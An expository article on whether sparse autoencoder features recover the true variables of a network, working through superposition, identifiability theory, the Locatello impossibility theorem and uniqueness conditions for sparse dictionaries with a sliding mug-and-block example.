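# Do sparse autoencoder features recover the variables that drive a model's dynamics?

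## Sparse autoencoders, hidden variables and what it means to recover them

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages, and each stage produces a list of numbers, its activations. These must contain whatever the network has extracted from its input, but rarely in a form a person can read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network meant to make them readable. It learns to rebuild the activations by adding together a few directions from a large set, and people often assume that these directions are the variables the first network works with. Whether they are is a question of identifiability, the part of statistics that studies when data can determine the value of something unobserved.

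The question matters most for networks that must track a changing state. A world model predicts how an environment changes, usually given the actions taken in it. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A language model predicts the next piece of text, which often depends on a state the text only implies, such as the position in a chess game after a list of moves.

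### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In many networks one neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes single neurons, the natural units to inspect, hard to interpret. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that this happens because a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept gets a direction and the directions overlap. They trained small networks to compress five concepts into two numbers. When the concepts were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

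Overlap does little harm if the overlapping concepts seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each present (1) or absent (0), share the single number $h = s_1 - s_2$. If a positive $h$ is read as the first concept and a negative $h$ as the second, the only mistakes come when both are present and cancel. When each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this rule accounts for about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the concepts are.

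An SAE is an attempt to undo this packing. In the basic form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an encoder turns the activation $h$ into a code $c$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $h$:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(h - b) + b'\big), \qquad \hat h = Dc + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets $W$, $D$, $b$ and $b'$. Each coordinate of $c$ is a feature. The matrix $D$ is the dictionary, and its columns are the atoms, the directions that the features add to the activation. The support is the set of features that are active on a given input. (Much of the literature also uses "feature" for the concept stored in the network, which hides the question of whether the two agree.) Training minimises

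$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the features. This pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay active. Gao and colleagues prefer a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values in the code.

Shi and colleagues use an arrangement with two-dimensional activations and three atoms of length one, 120 degrees apart: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom, and there are no biases. The activation $(-1, 1.73)$, which is twice $d_2$, gives the products $-1$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU sets the negative products to zero, so the code is $(0, 2, 0)$ and the decoder reconstructs the activation exactly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is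 0.2 and comes entirely from the penalty. Reducing the 2 in the code to 1.95 would lower the loss slightly, which is the shrinkage just mentioned. The activation $d_1 + d_2$ has the code $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so its reconstruction is half the right length. If all three concepts are present in equal amounts, the atoms sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that activation from one with no concepts present.

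Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic applied an SAE to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's summary, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI fitted an SAE with 16 million features to GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. Both are post-hoc dictionaries, meaning the researchers fitted them to a network that was already trained.

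Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its atoms densely through activation space, but it would have no interpretable structure.

### Hidden variables, and variables that move

To judge whether features are right, we need to say what they should match. Identifiability theory assumes that hidden variables $z$ produce the data through an unknown function, $x = g(z)$. The network then computes its activations from the data, $h = f(x)$. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, apply this picture to SAEs. In their example, $z$ is a long list of zeros and ones, and a 1 in place 42 puts an elephant in the image. The function $g$ is nonlinear, because a scene with an elephant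 and a pink ball gives a sharp image of both, while adding separate images of each gives a blur. Researchers observe neither $z$ nor $g$, but they hope the SAE's code matches $z$ anyway. Klindt and colleagues concede that the starting assumption is somewhat controversial, since it resembles belief in a Platonic reality behind the data.

Now consider a table with a mug and a block on it, each free to slide along its own straight track. The mug is at position $p$ and the block at $q$, both measured from the middle of the table. One action, $a$, pushes only the mug, and another, $b$, pushes only the block. The transition, the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the actions, is

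$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = q_t + b_t$$

A camera above the table takes the images $x$. The positions $p$ and $q$ are world variables, which are quantities in the process that generates the data. An action-conditioned model takes $a$ and $b$ as inputs when it predicts the next image.

An elephant is absent from nearly every image, and an SAE's sparsity rule depends on this kind of absence. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) states the usual assumption that the activation is a fixed matrix times a list of non-negative concept values, each of them zero on the same share of inputs. Its sharpest results take that share to be close to one. The mug's position, by contrast, has a value in every frame, and $p = 0$ only means that the mug is in the middle rather than absent.

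A ReLU code also cannot be negative. If the activation holds the position along one direction, $h = p\,d$, the SAE needs two atoms, $d$ for the right half of the table and $-d$ for the left. One variable then becomes two features, each of which is zero on one side of the table. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that trained SAEs often contain such opposing pairs.

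The mug's position also follows from its previous position and the last push, whereas someone looking at a single photograph of an elephant can't see what led to the elephant being there. If the mug kept sliding after a push, its velocity would be another variable, which no single photograph would show.

### What counts as recovery

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable when two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. With enough flips, the frequency of heads determines a coin's bias. A computer could simulate the coin by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of flips can distinguish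 a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 10 and standard deviation of 20. If we assume that $\sigma = 1$, the data determine $\mu$.

A claim of identifiability therefore comes in two parts, the assumptions and the ambiguity left over under them. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable neural networks, adds the proviso that such a result is useful only if the leftover ambiguity is narrow. For the mug and the block, the possibilities run from nearly worthless to nearly harmless:

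| Leftover ambiguity | What the learned coordinates might be | What one can still read from them |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible map | $p + q^3$ and $p + q + q^3$ | The state as a whole, but only through an unknown nonlinear formula |
| Invertible linear map | $2p + q$ and $p + q$ | Each position, as a weighted sum of the coordinates |
| Rotation | $(p + q)/\sqrt 2$ and $(q - p)/\sqrt 2$ | Distances between states as well |
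| Order and scale | $100q$ and $-p$ | Each position from one coordinate, in unknown units and direction |

According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), general deep latent-variable models, which are networks that generate data from hidden variables, start in the top row. Warping the variables and changing $g$ to match leaves the data unchanged. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) shows that listing all such warpings is equivalent to listing the parameter settings that produce the same data.

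Each step down the table requires another assumption. The conditions in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) determine the variables up to a linear map and a separate rescaling curve for each variable, and the linear map often reduces to a reordering. Normalising the variables removes stretching but not rotation, as *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) notes.

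For images, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, obtain the result in the rotation row by assuming that $g$ roughly preserves distances. In their example, which is similar to the mug, a white square slides across a black image. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distance along the path of images is proportional to the distance the square moves. If the autoencoder's decoder also roughly preserves distances and its reconstruction is perfect, its coordinates are close to a rotated copy of the true ones. If the variables are also independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals, removes the rotation.

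Suppose a model works in the rotated coordinates $u = (p + q)/\sqrt 2$ and $v = (q - p)/\sqrt 2$. A push $a$ on the mug adds $a/\sqrt 2$ to $u$ and subtracts the same amount from $v$. The model predicts the next image exactly as well as one that works in $p$ and $q$, but neither $u$ nor $v$ is the position of any object. People who use SAEs label features one at a time, so they need the kind of recovery in the bottom row.

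SAEs make their own assumptions, which depend on their design. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that a ReLU SAE assumes a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest, while a TopK SAE assumes that concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. They compare this to a theorem by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that the true variables cannot be identified from data without such assumptions.

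### Three questions in "true features"

The question of whether an SAE has found a network's "true features" can mean any of three things. It can mean whether a feature matches a world variable, such as the mug's position. It can mean whether a feature matches a used variable, which is a quantity in the activations that the network's later computation or output depends on. Or it can mean whether another SAE, trained from scratch on the same activations, would also contain the feature. In their work on representation learning, Nelson and colleagues call agreement with the world structural identifiability and agreement between training runs statistical identifiability.

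Suppose a robot policy only has to reach for the mug. The block is in every image, so its position $q$ may well survive in the activations, and a feature may follow $q$ perfectly even though nothing downstream uses that feature. A policy that only has to keep the two objects apart could act on the gap $p - q$ alone. A feature for the gap would then match a variable the policy uses without matching either position.

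Getting the same features from repeated training runs doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the underlying variables either. If the behaviour policy, the rule that chose the actions in the training data, always pushes both objects at once and by equal amounts, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, every movement lies along $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$. The sparsest dictionary for the movements has its atoms along those two lines, so repeated runs could all return "moved together" and "moved apart", neither of which is the motion of the mug alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly warn that if sentiment and topic always change together in text data, even a method with a theoretical guarantee will not separate them.

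A match with the world in one run also doesn't guarantee repeatability, since one SAE may contain a feature for the mug by luck and the next may not. This makes the match hard to trust. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, agreement between runs is a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth, and SAEs on real networks often fall short of it.

Use is the hardest of these to test, because even a successful edit can mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recount a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues that carries over to the table. Let the activation have two coordinates. One holds $q$, but nothing reads it. The other is always zero, but the output depends on it. An experimenter picks the direction $(1, 1)$ and, along that direction only, swaps in the value from another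 scene, where the block is at $q'$. The activation moves from $(q, 0)$ to

$$\left(q + \tfrac{q' - q}{2},\; \tfrac{q' - q}{2}\right)$$

The edit makes the output depend on the block's position through a previously dormant coordinate. The opposite error can occur when a network has two redundant routes to the same output, because deleting a feature it uses may then change nothing.

### Stating the claim

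Joshi and colleagues propose that anyone making such a claim should name the target quantity (the estimand), the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of answers that fit the evidence equally well. They argue that an SAE's low reconstruction error and well-labelled features establish only that a sparse code with a low loss exists. The usual claim is that this code equals the true concepts up to order and scale, but other sparse codes may reach a similar loss. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly treats inference without identifiability as ill-posed.

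For the robot that reaches for the mug, a claim in this form might be that the feature equals the mug's position as the policy uses it, apart from units and direction. Setting the feature to values it takes in ordinary scenes would shift the robot's reach by the corresponding distance, and the data would rule out the possibility that the feature mixes the mug's position with the block's.

Some researchers doubt that so much is necessary. Nanda and colleagues would judge an interpretability method by its success on well-chosen tasks, whether or not it recovers the underlying variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task carries over to another only if the first has ruled out internal explanations that would fail on the second, and they cite SAE-based classifiers that fail when the data change. But they also accept that some tasks require less than others. A yes-or-no classifier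 works on any linear remix of the variables, and steering a model's behaviour may need only the right group of directions, while editing a single item of knowledge needs the individual variable. For example, recovery up to a linear remix is enough to tell whether the mug is to the left of the block, but changing the mug's position inside the model by editing one feature, without changing the block's, requires recovery up to order and scale.

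## Why observations alone cannot fix the variables

A researcher cannot recover the variables up to order and scale from photographs of the table alone, however many there are. Quite different sets of variables can produce exactly the same photographs, so the researcher needs a further assumption to rule out the wrong ones.

### Rotating two Gaussian variables

Suppose the mug's position $p$ and the block's position $q$ are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the camera is linear, so every image is $x = p\,d_1 + q\,d_2$ for two fixed pixel patterns $d_1$ and $d_2$. Rotating the positions by 45 degrees gives the coordinates $u = (p+q)/\sqrt 2$ and $v = (q-p)/\sqrt 2$ from earlier.

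The variances of $u$ and $v$ are both $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is half the variance of $q$ minus half the variance of $p$, which is zero. The average fourth power of $u$ is $(3 + 6 + 3)/4 = 3$, the same as for $p$. All other statistics match too, because the joint density of two such Gaussians depends only on the squared distance from the centre, and a rotation preserves distance. For example, the scene $p = 2$, $q = 1$ becomes $u = 2.12$, $v = -0.71$, and the squares add up to 5 in both cases.

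We cannot learn more from the images, because a camera with the patterns $(d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt 2$ for $u$ and $(d_2 - d_1)/\sqrt 2$ for $v$ would produce exactly the same image of every scene. Statisticians have long known this problem as factor rotation. Hyvärinen and colleagues also explain it by counting. Means and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution completely. Mixing two variables takes four numbers, but two-dimensional data supply only three, namely two variances and one covariance.

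With a linear camera, the problem disappears if the variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. Suppose each position is uniform between $-1$ and $1$. The scenes then fill a square, and rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, which is a different distribution. After rescaling to variance 1, the average fourth power is 1.8 for $p$ and 2.4 for $u$, which is closer to the Gaussian value of 3. Mixtures of independent variables tend to be more Gaussian than the original variables, so linear independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the originals by finding the least Gaussian directions.

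### Nonlinear mixing

Real cameras are not linear in this sense, since moving a mug changes which pixels it covers. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, non-Gaussian variables no longer help. In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and showed how to construct families of them.

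Their construction generalises one that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. Take any two random variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace $x_2$ with its rank among all cases that share the same $x_1$:

$$r(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

Whatever the value of $x_1$, this rank is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of $x_1$.

For the table, suppose each position is measured from one end of its track, so that $p$ and $q$ are uniform between 0 and 1. Let the first variable be the sum $s = p + q$, and let the second be the rank of $q$, meaning the fraction of scenes with the same $s$ that have a smaller $q$. Among scenes with $s = 0.5$, the block's position $q$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so $q = 0.3$ has rank 0.6. Among scenes with $s = 0.8$, the same $q$ has rank 0.375. In general, the rank is $q/s$ when $s$ is at most 1, and $(1-p)/(2-s)$ otherwise. The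 sum and the rank are independent, and together they determine both positions. A method that looks only for independent variables could therefore return this pair just as well as $p$ and $q$.

Other functions of the two positions would serve as a starting point just as well as the sum. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, because any observed variable could count as an independent component if independence were the only criterion. In a photograph, that variable could be the brightness of a single pixel.

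### The Locatello theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem for machine learning. A disentangled representation is one in which changing a single true variable changes a single learned coordinate. The theorem takes two or more independent variables $z$ whose distribution has a density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

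$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

In other words, changing any one of the old variables changes all of the new ones.

The proof constructs such a map from a rotation. Write $F$ for the function that converts each variable to its rank between 0 and 1, and $\Phi$ for the function that does the same for a standard Gaussian. Let $A$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, with no zero entries. Then

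$$f(z) = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\Big)$$

Reading from the inside out, $F$ makes each variable uniform and $\Phi^{-1}$ makes it Gaussian. The matrix $A$ mixes the variables without changing their joint distribution, just as the rotation did above. The last two functions return them to their original scale. Here are the numbers for positions uniform between $-1$ and $1$ and a 45-degree rotation, first for one scene and then for the same scene after a push on the mug:

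| Stage | Mug at 0.6, block at −0.4 | Mug at 0.8, block at −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| Gaussian values | 0.84, −0.52 | 1.28, −0.52 |
| After the rotation | 0.22, −0.97 | 0.54, −1.28 |
| Ranks again | 0.59, 0.17 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| New variables | 0.18, −0.67 | 0.41, −0.80 |

Moving only the mug changed both new variables. Over all scenes, the new variables are still independent and uniform between $-1$ and $1$, so they fill the same square as the positions rather than the diamond that revealed the simple rotation.

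The new variables also produce the same images. If $g$ is the function that turns positions into images, then $g \circ f^{-1}$ converts the new variables back into positions and then produces the same image. A representation that separates the mug's position from the block's must mix the new variables, and vice versa. A method that receives only images cannot tell which pair to separate. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2020) points out that more data would not help, because both pairs fit even infinitely many images equally well.

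### Twelve thousand trained models

Despite the theorem, real learning methods could still usually find the right variables, because real images and networks are not arbitrary. Locatello and colleagues tested this with more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few noisy numbers (ten in this study) and then rebuild the image from them.

The study compared six methods. Some limited how much information the ten learned coordinates could carry, and others penalised statistical dependence between them. The study ran each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image data sets whose true variables were known. It used six scores to measure how well the coordinates separated those variables. One score, the mutual information gap, measures how much more information the most informative coordinate carries about a variable than the second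 most informative one.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed.

This would matter less if researchers could pick out the lucky runs, but the scores require the true variables, which are unknown in any real application. Locatello and colleagues therefore looked for substitutes that need no labels, including the reconstruction error and the training objective itself. None had a consistent relationship with the scores. They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on labelled data and reusing them elsewhere. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen setting, run with a new seed, did at least as well as a randomly selected model:

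| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

The right-hand column covers unlabelled data sets, where the advantage over choosing at random is small. Even when the setting is well chosen, the seed is still random.

Meeting a training criterion also did not guarantee the property it was meant to produce. The penalties generally made the noisy numbers less correlated. But researchers normally use the noise-free averages of those numbers as the representation, and these averages generally became more correlated as the penalty grew. The one clear exception was a method that directly penalised correlations between the averages.

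These results date from 2019 and concern variational autoencoders on small, mostly artificial images, so the percentages do not carry over to SAEs, though the difficulty of choosing between runs may well do so. Most SAE research has concentrated on reconstruction error, one of the measures that failed in the 2019 study, and Nelson and colleagues liken the disagreement between SAE training runs to the non-identifiability in that study. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by the same team, reached the same conclusions with more than 14,000 models on eight data sets. Their commentary mentions a newer heuristic, from Duan and colleagues, that selects models by their stability. However, runs can agree on the wrong variables, as the example of objects that always move together or apart showed.

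Locatello and colleagues argued that success is still possible but depends on inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some solutions over others and are often built into a network or its training. A model needs these assumptions to arrive at one solution, and the data must have a matching structure for that solution to be the true one. They asked researchers to state their assumptions openly, and recommended moving from unordered, unlabelled images to data with some labels, groupings or time order, and to learners that interact with their surroundings.

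### What changes with a linear dictionary

The false solutions in the theorem require a generator, $g \circ f^{-1}$, that undoes $f$. A flexible neural decoder can approximate such a generator, but an SAE's decoder is only a matrix plus a constant. In the uniform example, $f$ bends the square of scenes, and no matrix can straighten it. If the activations are a linear mixture of the positions, an SAE therefore cannot reconstruct them from the new variables in the table.

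Restricting the mixing function is an established way around the impossibility. Hyvärinen notes on his *Publications* page that the 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles. Linear mixing, which SAEs assume, is another such restriction. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, dictionary learning differs from linear ICA only in allowing noise and more components than dimensions.

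The theorem's conditions also exclude the kind of variable that SAEs are designed for. A variable for a concept that is absent from 90% of inputs is exactly zero 90% of the time. Unlike the mug's position, it therefore has no probability density, and the theorem as stated does not apply. The theorem also requires the variables to be independent, although Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold without independence.

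So an SAE may succeed where the theorem rules out a general method, but only if its assumptions of linearity and sparsity are true. The linearity assumption concerns the network's activations, which depend nonlinearly on the world. Suppose the network learned from images alone and stored the new variables from the table, each along its own direction. An SAE that recovered both perfectly would still have features that mix the mug with the block.

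When the sparsity assumption is false, it can select the wrong axes. Suppose a network stores the two positions, uniform between $-1$ and $1$, along two perpendicular directions. An SAE with two opposing pairs of atoms at right angles can reconstruct every activation exactly, however the pairs are turned. But its average L1 penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, depends on the angle. When the atoms line up with the true positions, it is

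$$E|p| + E|q| = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$$

When they lie along the diagonals, it is

$$E|u| + E|v| = \frac{2}{\sqrt 2}\,E|p+q| = \frac{2}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{2}{3} \approx 0.94$$

Training would therefore favour the diagonals, where each feature responds to a mixture of the two positions. A TopK SAE that keeps one active feature has the same problem. Its average squared error is $1/6$ with the true axes and $1/12$ with the diagonals, because the scenes farthest from the centre are in the corners of the square. The preference reverses for variables that are usually absent, and this makes uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries possible.

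### Gaussian activations have no preferred axes

If the two positions are instead independent Gaussians with variance 1, the average penalty is about 1.60 at every angle. This lack of dependence on angle is a special case of a general symmetry.

Take any SAE with dictionary $D$, encoder matrix $W$ and decoder bias $b$, and let $Q$ be any rotation. Rotate every activation from $h$ to $Qh$, and replace $D$ with $QD$, $W$ with $WQ^\top$ and $b$ with $Qb$. The encoder then computes

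$$WQ^\top(Qh - Qb) = W(h - b)$$

so the code is exactly what it was before. The new reconstruction is the old one rotated by $Q$, and its error has the same length:

$$\lVert Qh - Q\hat h \rVert = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert$$

Rotating the data and the dictionary together changes neither term of the loss, whatever the activations are.

If the activations are Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance in every direction, rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. The rotated SAE therefore has the same average loss on the original activations as the original SAE, so every rotation of an optimal dictionary is also optimal. This holds for any number of atoms and for TopK SAEs, because rotating the SAE and the activations together leaves the codes unchanged. A training run still returns one dictionary, but its orientation depends on the random initialization and the training sample.

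A related symmetry appears when one rotates the code instead of the data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) considers a linear autoencoder whose atoms have length one and lie at right angles. Rotating its code and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the reconstruction of every input unchanged, whatever the distribution of the data. A sparsity penalty normally breaks this symmetry, because rotation spreads one active coordinate over several. The paper also proves that any linear predictor that uses the whole code has an exact counterpart for the rotated code. A probe, a simple predictor trained on a network's activations, could therefore predict the mug's position equally well from either code, so its accuracy would not show which coordinates were right.

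Some world models are trained to have activations with this symmetry. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the next frame's embedding, the network's numerical summary of the frame, rather than its pixels. A variant called LeJEPA also pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that, when the world's variables are independent Gaussians, the best possible LeJEPA embedding is a rotated copy of them. Such an embedding would contain the entire state of the table, and a linear probe could recover the mug's position exactly. But fitting an SAE to the embeddings one frame at a time would not favour aligning an atom with the mug. *DSReg* (2026) aims to close this gap by recovering each variable, up to order and sign, while the world model is being trained.

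The problem remains when the variances are unequal. Let $h = Az$, where $z$ is a list of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1 and $A$ is an unknown mixing matrix. The distribution of $h$ depends only on $AA^\top$, which is the same for $A$ and $AQ$ for any orthogonal matrix $Q$. An SAE might now settle on particular axes, but they would reflect how the variance is distributed, not which direction represents the mug. With 768-dimensional activations and as many variables, $A$ has 589,824 entries, but the covariance matrix of the activations has only 295,296 distinct entries. No method that treats the activations as an unordered collection can therefore determine $A$. This argument does not cover methods that also use the order of the frames or a record of the pushes.

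## When sparsity makes a dictionary unique

The best argument for trusting SAE features comes from Klindt and colleagues and has two steps. First, training makes a network's activations an invertible linear mixture of the world variables. Second, sparse coding undoes the mixture by finding the dictionary that reconstructs the activations from the fewest active atoms. If both steps succeed, the features match the world variables one to one, up to order and scale.

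The first step rests on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks that classify their inputs. The theorem assumes that the variables lie on a sphere, clustered by class, and that the network ends in a linear classifier. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the activations are a linear function of the variables, no matter how nonlinear the process that produced the data. Klindt and colleagues also looked for this linearity in a trained image network. The sum of the activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball roughly matched the activations for a picture of both, and ten further examples supported the finding.

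The two steps rely on conflicting assumptions. The theorem assumes as many activation dimensions as variables, but under superposition there are fewer dimensions. The theorem's variables are also rarely zero, while sparse coding needs variables that are mostly zero. Klindt and colleagues list both mismatches as open problems. With Gaussian variables, as in the LeJEPA result, the first step succeeds, but the second cannot recover the variables because their distribution has no preferred axes.

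### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose the first step has worked, so that $h = Az$, where each column of $A$ is the direction of one variable and at most $k$ entries of $z$ are nonzero. The second step depends on whether a different dictionary could produce the same activations with equally sparse codes.

If only one variable is active at a time, the activations lie on separate lines through the origin, one for each variable. A dictionary with as many atoms as there are variables can reconstruct each activation from a single atom only if it has an atom on every line. The dictionary is therefore unique except for the order and scale of its atoms.

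With three variables in three dimensions and two active at a time, activations that share the same active pair fill a plane. The direction $d_1$ lies where the plane for variables 1 and 2 meets the plane for variables 1 and 3, so data with all three pairs determine all three directions. But if variables 1 and 3 never occur together, only two planes remain, and they meet along $d_2$. We could then replace $d_1$ with almost any other direction in the plane for variables 1 and 2 without losing accuracy or sparsity.

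Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version of the uniqueness result. They assume that two different codes with at most $k$ active entries never give the same activation (the spark condition). This holds when every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent. Then, given enough samples from every possible support, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the data with $k$-sparse codes equals the true one up to order and scale.

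The proof relies on any alternative dictionary having only finitely many possible supports. Among many samples with the same true support, some must therefore also share a support in the alternative dictionary, so the atoms in the two supports span the same subspace. Hillar and Sommer then show that if all these subspaces match, the individual atoms must match too.

If the codes are random, $k+1$ samples from each support are enough. An SAE with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active, has about $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible supports, so no data set could include samples from all of them. However, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that far fewer supports can be enough. The main requirement is that the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common. For example, if 16 atoms are arranged in a four-by-four grid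 and the supports are the rows and columns, each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column. This uses eight supports instead of all 1,820, although the theorem still requires 5,461 samples from each.

The result also allows for noise. As long as the reconstruction error is small, the error in the recovered atoms grows in proportion to it. With larger reconstruction errors, a dictionary can merge two variables. For example, suppose the atoms $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ never occur together. A single atom halfway between them, $(0.5, 0.5)$, represents either one with an error of 0.71, so a dictionary that merges them is an acceptable solution if we tolerate errors that large.

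In practice, researchers also have to guess the number of atoms. For the grid, the theorem guarantees that a dictionary of 16 atoms contains all 16 true ones, but a dictionary of 17 is guaranteed to contain only 15 of them, and a dictionary of 20 only 12. The larger dictionaries may still contain the rest.

### Similar atoms and ambiguous codes

Real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, so it is not enough that different codes give different activations. The activations must also be far enough apart. The restricted isometry property ensures this. A dictionary $D$ has the property at level $\delta$, with $\delta < 1$, if

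$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. In other words, a sparse code and its activation have nearly the same length. The difference between two codes with $k$ active entries can have $2k$ nonzero entries, so the property must hold for vectors that dense. If two codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation, then $D(z - z') = 0$, and the left-hand inequality forces them to be equal.

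For two atoms of length one, the smallest $\delta$ is the absolute value of their cosine. If the cosine is 0.9, the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 1.41 apart, but their activations are 0.45 apart. If the atoms point in opposite directions, the property fails completely, because adding the same amount to both features leaves the activation unchanged. The property therefore rules out the pair of atoms that a ReLU SAE needs for the mug's position.

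In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove that codes can remain ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. Their construction works with two active atoms. Let the dictionary contain

$$(1, 0),\quad (0, 1),\quad (0.89, 0.45),\quad (0.45, 0.89)$$

The activation $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes reconstruct it exactly with two active features, but they share none of those features. Two training runs could therefore learn identical atoms and still use different ones to represent the same input. An L1 penalty would favour the second code, whose coefficients sum to 1.49 rather than 2, but a TopK SAE's objective would not favour either.

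Checking the isometry property directly is infeasible for a large dictionary because it covers every combination of atoms, many of which never occur in the data. In an example from Garfinkle and Hillar, five atoms are perpendicular and a sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The first, third, fifth and sixth atoms are therefore linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for codes with two active atoms. But if the six atoms form a ring and only neighbours are ever active together, the data still determine the dictionary, because no two of the observed pairs combine to give those four atoms.

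Nelson and colleagues make similar use of the data. Their approximate isometry condition applies only to atoms from the combined supports of two observed inputs. They add two assumptions about the codes:

- **Rich supports.** For each atom, some two inputs have that atom and no other in common. For each pair of atoms, some two inputs with no active atom in common contain one each.
- **Diverse values.** Among inputs with the same support, the active features vary freely enough to fill some volume, rather than staying on a thinner surface.

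Under these conditions, two SAEs with low enough error must have nearly the same atoms and nearly the same codes, apart from order and sign. The differences between them shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help formalise the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. While doing this, they found that their original diversity assumption was too weak and replaced it with the one above.

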